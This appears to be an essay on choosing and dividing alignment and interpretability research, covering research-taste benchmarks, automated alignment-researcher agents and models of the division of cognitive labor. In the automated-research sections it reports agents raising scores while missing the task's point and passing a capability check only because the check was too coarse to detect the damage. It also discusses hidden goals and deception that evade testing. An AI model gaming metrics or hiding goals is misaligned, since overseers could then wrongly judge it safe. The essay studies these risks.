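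The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. A model that guessed would get 60% or better about one time in 26, and the best of a dozen models guessing independently would do so more than a third of the time. Baig and colleagues say they can draw few conclusions about which models are better.

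Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. This is some evidence, from a small sample, that models that are good at carrying out tasks don't necessarily agree with experts about which tasks to choose.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If all 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how neatly each one answers it. They think future models could do as well as people.

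On LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models couldn't, and doubted that either group had the resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark may therefore understate what a model could do with a search engine and more time. It may also overstate how well the experts judge, since it leaves out the close calls that mentors and funders regularly face.

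The labels also record which projects experts preferred rather than which ones worked. In early 2024, a panel of interpretability researchers might well have preferred a proposal to build a better sparse autoencoder over one to compare existing autoencoders with ordinary probes. A model whose choices matched theirs would have scored well, even though the comparison was the more useful project.

### What agents do with a score

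Carrying out research proposals is getting cheap, though judging them remains hard. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Their score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 1 means that the strong model does as well as it would have with correct labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

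In August 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the idea to ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model for about half an hour each, and shared the results. They could continue for up to 48 hours. For each test of the failure, the team measured

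share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five tests. Unlike an ordinary average, the geometric mean falls to zero if any one test fails to improve, so an agent couldn't make up for a neglected test by doing very well on the others.

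The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. But the 20% is an average over six researchers, while the 85% is the best of many attempts. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human idea closed about two-thirds of the gap or slightly more. The human researchers also had no chance to test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest,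 and recommend that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

That division of labour is likely because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150. Human guidance within the task also had no detectable benefit. The team gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own, and the two groups did about equally well.

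### Choosing what to score

People still chose the ten failures for the agents to work on, the tests for each and the limits on acceptable damage. When agents worked on only one test, the result didn't generalise, so a careless choice here could have produced a high score without making the model any safer.

The rules for choosing tests also leave out some problems. A test could be used only if the model initially scored below 0.9, to leave enough room for improvement. This is sensible, but a model that deceives people once in a thousand conversations would score about 0.999 on a test that counted such cases, so the test would be excluded. Chen and colleagues list rare and unknown failures as the first weakness of their approach, because without a test the agents have no score to improve. A hidden goal that shows up only outside testing would be an extreme case of such a failure.

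A method can also score well while making the model worse in other ways. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, yet the ability to follow precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The agents had still satisfied the rule as written, because the check used 200 prompts and could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

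Some interpretability problems already have a score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) includes auditing games and challenges involving a model's internals among the tasks people could give to AI agents. People would still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and it is much harder to measure whether a technique will keep working on smarter models.

Lowering reconstruction error would have suited such agents well. In early 2024, they might have produced that year's sparse autoencoder designs in days, or compared each design with an ordinary probe, depending on what researchers asked them to do. When experiments take less work, researchers can go wrong faster by optimizing a badly chosen measure, but they can also discover the mistake more easily.

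AI systems may eventually take over the choice as well. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which means choosing what mountain to climb, from tactical taste, which means choosing how to climb it. Models already seem strong on the tactical side. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments for a problem it had been given. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. (This is Andy Myers, not the Myers who studied NIH grants.)

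*IdeaTaste* (2026) seems to find the reverse. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the communities' general directions but rarely their concrete approaches. Part of the difference probably comes from what each study counts as success. A model can predict where a field is heading from its past papers without being able to judge whether it should go there. Experts also gave the lowest marks to AI proposals that no human paper resembled, so today's experts don't seem to see the models' unusual ideas as neglected opportunities.

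Models may be least helpful where a negative answer would matter. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, draws on the survey of scientists that Bao, Wu and colleagues described. No model in the survey spontaneously generated a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect, while people did so more freely. In interpretability, one of the most useful hypotheses anyone tested was that a popular tool adds nothing to a simple baseline.

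Whoever sets a problem must also be able to recognise a real answer. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three sets of runs at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled output. Researchers who read it often came away with wrong impressions, and the agents sometimes raised a score while missing the point of the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors like these could lead a company to conclude that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues avoided much of that danger by choosing failures with objective tests. A company that wants to know whether its next model has a hidden goal has no such test. The experts who would have to design one agreed on which proposals were better only 53% of the time before discussing them.

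## How should a field divide its effort among approaches?

When nobody can tell in advance which approach will work, a field has reason to back several. A single researcher can't easily do that within one career, and if every researcher picks the approach that gives them the best odds of success, the field may be worse off.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build toy models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one person the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure. Each chemist considered only which method was better, but the group needed to consider how much one more person would add to each method's chance of success.

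Scientists can work on an idea without believing it, but Kitcher argues that those who want only to reach the truth themselves will still work on the likelier idea. Pursuing the less likely one makes sense for them only as members of a group. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to show that continents couldn't move, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory that they do. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology even if du Toit was being unreasonable. He says the same of Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning, which turned out to be wrong.

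### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose ten researchers can work on approach A or approach B. With *n* people, the chances of success are

*P*<sub>A</sub>(*n*) = 0.6(1 − 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>)

*P*<sub>B</sub>(*n*) = 0.3(1 − 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>)

One person has an 18% chance of success with approach A and a 9% chance with approach B, so anyone choosing alone picks A. But each new person adds 30% less than the one before. If all ten people work on A, the chance of success is 58%, and the tenth person adds less than one percentage point.

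Now move three people to B. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.551)(1 − 0.197) = 0.64

No other split does better. Moving three people costs A about 3 points, but in about 9% of cases B succeeds where A fails.

The advantage depends heavily on independence.

| How the approaches are related | All ten on A | Seven on A, three on B |
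|---|---|---|
| They can't both succeed | 58% | 75% |
| They are independent | 58% | 64% |
| B succeeds only when A does | 58% | 55% |

To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that methods A and B can't both succeed, which makes splitting researchers between them look especially good. If B works only when A does, the three people on B add nothing. The seven-to-three split is worthwhile as long as A would also succeed in fewer than about 84% of the cases where B does. If the methods are independent, that share is 55%, so the split is still worthwhile.

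Partial dependence between approaches can remove most of the benefit of splitting effort. Suppose A and B both rest on an assumption that has a 70% chance of being true, are otherwise independent, and have the same individual chances of success as before. The best split is then eight to two, and it raises the chance of success only from 58% to 59%. A field can therefore have several teams using different methods and still gain little from the variety if those methods share an assumption.

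### What prizes do to the split

Kitcher next imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize, and assumes that everyone using a successful method is equally likely to win it. In the example, when all ten people work on A, each has a 5.8% chance of winning. Someone who moves to B alone has a 9% chance, and a second person also gains by moving. A third would reduce their own chance by moving, so the group settles at eight on A and two on B, with a 63% chance of success. By each pursuing the prize, the chemists come close to the best split without anyone planning it.

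In that calculation, each approach has its own prize. Science more often follows the priority rule, which gives the first discoverer nearly all the credit. If the people working on A and B compete for one prize, and a coin toss decides who was first when both approaches succeed, only one person moves to B and the chance of success is 61%. More people stay with the favourite under this rule because those working on the backup get nothing if they finish second.

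In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defends the priority rule, which rewards only the first to make a discovery, as an efficient way to allocate researchers, especially when repeating the discovery would add little benefit to society. That condition often fails in interpretability. A second method for detecting hidden goals is valuable if it catches models that the existing method misses, so rewarding only the first would give too few people a reason to develop it.

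Strevens's defence also depends on the first result being right. Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's work. The rule undervalues work like Drori's repeat of OpenAI's sparse-circuit experiments, which came second but showed that a neat circuit can misdescribe the model.

Some approaches also progress slowly until several people work on them, as another of Kitcher's curves shows. Suppose each approach needs five people to reach its full chance of success, which is 60% for A and 30% for B. One person who leaves A for B then has only a 3% chance of the prize, compared with 6% for staying. Three people who move together have 6.5% each, though any one of them would do better still by returning to A alone. Kitcher concludes that laboratory heads who can move a whole group may help a field spread out.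 Sparse models take a lot of computing power to train, so one researcher may not have been able to start work on them alone.

These models show that self-interest can produce a good split of effort, but not that it usually does. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) model scientists who must set other projects aside to work on a big new problem. The scientists' choices can spread people efficiently, but they don't always. Letting scientists publish partial solutions can even delay the full solution if it deters important contributors from joining.

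### How biomedicine searched, and how it might have

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) combines a model with data from a real field. It uses the same kind of chemical network as Foster and colleagues' study of risk-taking, and treats each experiment as a test of a possible new link between two molecules. A molecule counts as more important if it has more links, and a problem counts as harder if its two molecules are further apart in the network.

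The team used patents and millions of papers to estimate how scientists had chosen their experiments. Ball reports in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that the papers dated from 1976 to 2010 and that the team described each strategy with five parameters, including how strongly scientists preferred central molecules. Scientists mostly worked close to well-known molecules, and this preference grew stronger over time.

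Rzhetsky and colleagues then simulated thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network and counted how many experiments each needed to find a given share of the links. As Fortunato and colleagues summarise the results, scientists' actual strategy was best for uncovering 13% of the network, but other strategies were more efficient for uncovering half or all of it. Those strategies spread experiments more evenly than the actual one, which concentrated them around a few highly connected chemicals.

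UChicago Medicine reports that the efficient strategies also took more risk as the network filled in. Early on, few people have tested the pairs near an important molecule, so a cautious experiment often finds something. Later, researchers have already found most of the nearby links, and many of the remaining pairs are unrelated. Researchers then give up less by trying a long shot, because safe experiments have become less productive. James Evans, one of the study's authors, told Inside Science that one would expect scientists to make this shift, but they did the opposite.

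Unpublished failures make crowding worse. A later summary of *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes scientists in mature fields testing the same false hypotheses "again and again" because earlier negative results were never published. In the work's simulations, publishing failures substantially sped up discovery. Suppose exactly one of 20 candidate links is real. The field needs an average of 10.5 tests to find it if every team publishes its failures, but 20 if no team does and each picks at random.

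The estimated strategy is evidence about what scientists did, but the efficiency comparison comes from a model. The model treats all experiments as equally difficult and expensive, although distant links may cost more to test. It also scores a strategy by how fast it would find links that scientists eventually published, so discoveries that nobody has made don't count. Ball points out that explaining how a known drug works can be very useful without adding a link. A similar measure applied to interpretability could undervalue a careful explanation of one known behaviour.

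Drug development shows similar crowding. *The clinical trials puzzle* describes a model that closely matches the number of drugs aimed at each protein, but only if developers prefer proteins that others have already tested. With that preference, developers in the model try about 21 new targets a year, and 175 drugs, or 17% of the total, target the same protein.

### When sharing ends a search too soon

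Researchers can start out spread across several approaches and then converge too early. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists choosing between methods with uncertain success rates. Each scientist used whichever method currently looked better, and learned from their own results and those of colleagues they were in contact with. In some conditions, communities whose members knew less about one another's results were more likely to settle on the better method, but they took longer to agree.

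A field can abandon a better method because of bad luck. Suppose an old method works 50% of the time and a new one 60%. In ten trials, the new method will succeed four times or fewer about 17% of the time. If everyone sees those trials and goes back to the old method, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If three groups each run ten trials without sharing results, the chance that all three see four or fewer successes is about 0.5%. If they pool their 30 trials, the chance that the new method succeeds in fewer than half is about 10%. Pooling gives each group a better estimate, but it also makes it more likely that all three abandon the better method.

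Too much independence also does harm. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes Zollman (2010) as saying that diversity should last long enough to keep people from discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that it stops them from agreeing. Either limited communication or stubborn beliefs can achieve this, but both together can make disagreement last too long.

The result is a poor reason to tell researchers to keep secrets. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examines the model and finds that less communication helps only in a narrow range of conditions, where the problem is hard enough that misleading results are common. It concludes that reducing communication is generally bad advice.

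The best-known historical example of harm from too much sharing is also disputed. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was right. In the usual account, researchers dropped the idea because one large negative study by a prominent specialist, Eddy Palmer, spread too widely. Radomski and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, dispute that account and suspect that clear historical cases of such harm may be hard to find.

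Experiments with people give the idea more support. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on difficult statistical problems. Groups whose communication networks passed on information less efficiently consistently found better solutions. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes another experiment, in which people who saw one another's solutions only every third round still explored for themselves but could copy a good solution once somebody found it. Sharing results after a delay may therefore preserve some of the benefits of independence. However, these tasks were short and had clear scores, whereas a safety researcher may wait years to learn whether an approach was any good.

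### Mavericks, followers and the rules they move by

In 2009, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised Kitcher's and Strevens's models and proposed a different kind. Kitcher's chemists know roughly how promising each method is. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* explains that scientists in the new model explore an unknown landscape. Each point is a research approach, and its height is the value of what scientists would learn from it. They discover a point's height only by trying that approach.

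In the simulations, followers preferred approaches that others had already tried with success, while mavericks avoided them. Mavericks found the peaks much more effectively, and adding some to a population of followers improved its results. This suggests that a field needs people who deliberately avoid popular approaches.

Later work showed how much that conclusion depended on the model's rules. J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson reported in 2015 that errors in the original analysis had affected its conclusions, and that seeking out novelty need not be the best way to search. Johanna Thoma noted in the same year that the original model implied that everyone should be a maverick, which leaves no useful division of labour, and blamed implausible modelling choices. When scientists in a revised model could move further and knew enough about one another's work,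 a mixture of explorers and people who developed existing approaches did better. Some models therefore still support having both, but none of them can be used to determine the right proportion for a real field.

A more recent simulation, *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also models careers. Language models play researchers who choose topics, submit papers, apply for grants and leave when their money runs out. "Explorers" moved to distant topics, "exploiters" continued their existing work, and "cautious explorers" often moved to new topics nearby. By the tenth year, 41% of explorers were still active, compared with about 53% of the other two groups. Communities made up mostly of explorers covered more topics at first, but those made up mostly of cautious explorers stayed more diverse over the full ten years.

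The simulation shows how a field could lose variety by recruiting bold researchers but not supporting them for long enough. We can't use it to determine which strategy leads to the most discoveries, because the simulated researchers submitted papers retrieved from the real literature.

### Are interpretability's bets independent?

Google DeepMind's team tests simple methods on practical tasks, Gao's group at OpenAI trains sparse models with circuits that people can trace, and Anthropic combines audits, features and steering with open-ended exploration. Nobody seems to have planned this division of effort. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good distribution depends on institutions as well as on scientists' own incentives. In interpretability, a few companies have much of that institutional influence.

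We can't tell from headcounts alone whether the field divides its effort sensibly. Arb Research roughly estimates that about three times as many people work on reverse engineering as on pragmatic interpretability, so understanding for its own sake doesn't look neglected. But much of the reverse engineering work doesn't use sparse models. To calculate the best split, we would also need to know each approach's chance of success and how much one more person would add, and nobody has good estimates of either.

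One argument for funding both pragmatic work and sparse circuits is that they could fail for different reasons, so either could succeed in some situations where the other fails. Google DeepMind's pragmatic work could fail if future models deceive people in ways that today's proxy tasks don't capture. OpenAI's work on sparse circuits could fail if the circuits never scale to capable models, or if powerful AI arrives before they scale.

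The recent history is less encouraging, because in 2024 all three companies were trying to improve sparse autoencoders. They were separate organisations with different people, but they shared new designs quickly, and competition between them produced more versions of one idea instead of a wider range of ideas.

Staff and mentors also connect the companies. Nanda worked at Anthropic before leading Google DeepMind's team, and researchers from both companies have supervised projects through MATS. A newcomer trained by one team may bring its favourite tools and assumptions to another, which can spread good practice as well as mistakes. But there is some evidence from biomedicine that close ties make results less reliable. According to *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, biomedicine's defining features include repeated collaboration, star scientists,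 expensive shared equipment and common citations. Interpretability has all of these on a much smaller scale.

The strongest dependence between interpretability methods may come from their shared assumptions. Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all look for concepts as directions in a model's activations, so they could all miss a hidden goal that the model represents in some other way. Sparse circuits rely less on that assumption, but researchers still have to show that what they learn from a sparse model applies to an ordinary one. All of these methods also need access to a model's internals and people who can interpret the results. A safety method that needs neither, such as restricting what an untrusted model can do, is probably less likely to fail alongside them than another way of reading activations.

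The field's current spread of effort looks moderately sensible, but with fewer independent bets than you would expect from the number of teams. Researchers could measure part of the overlap between approaches by giving teams that use different ones the same set of models with planted goals, and recording how often one team succeeds where another fails. This test would compare only today's tools, and two approaches that overlap now could still diverge later.

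Sharing results quickly doesn't seem to have made the field abandon sparse autoencoders too soon, since work on them continued after Google DeepMind published its negative results in March 2025. Publishing those results also gave other teams a chance to avoid repeating the tests. The field's earlier rush into sparse autoencoders is a better example of crowding than its move away from them.

AI agents could make it easier to divide work among approaches. In the worked example, splitting ten researchers across approaches raises the chance of success by about 6 percentage points, but splitting 30 raises it by about 12, because when all 30 work on A, many of them add almost nothing. Agents could supply the extra workers cheaply. But copies of one model may tend toward the same ideas and miss the same problems, however many a company runs. All the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments ran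 on Claude Opus 4.8. A company that wants independent attempts may need to use different models as well as assign them different approaches.
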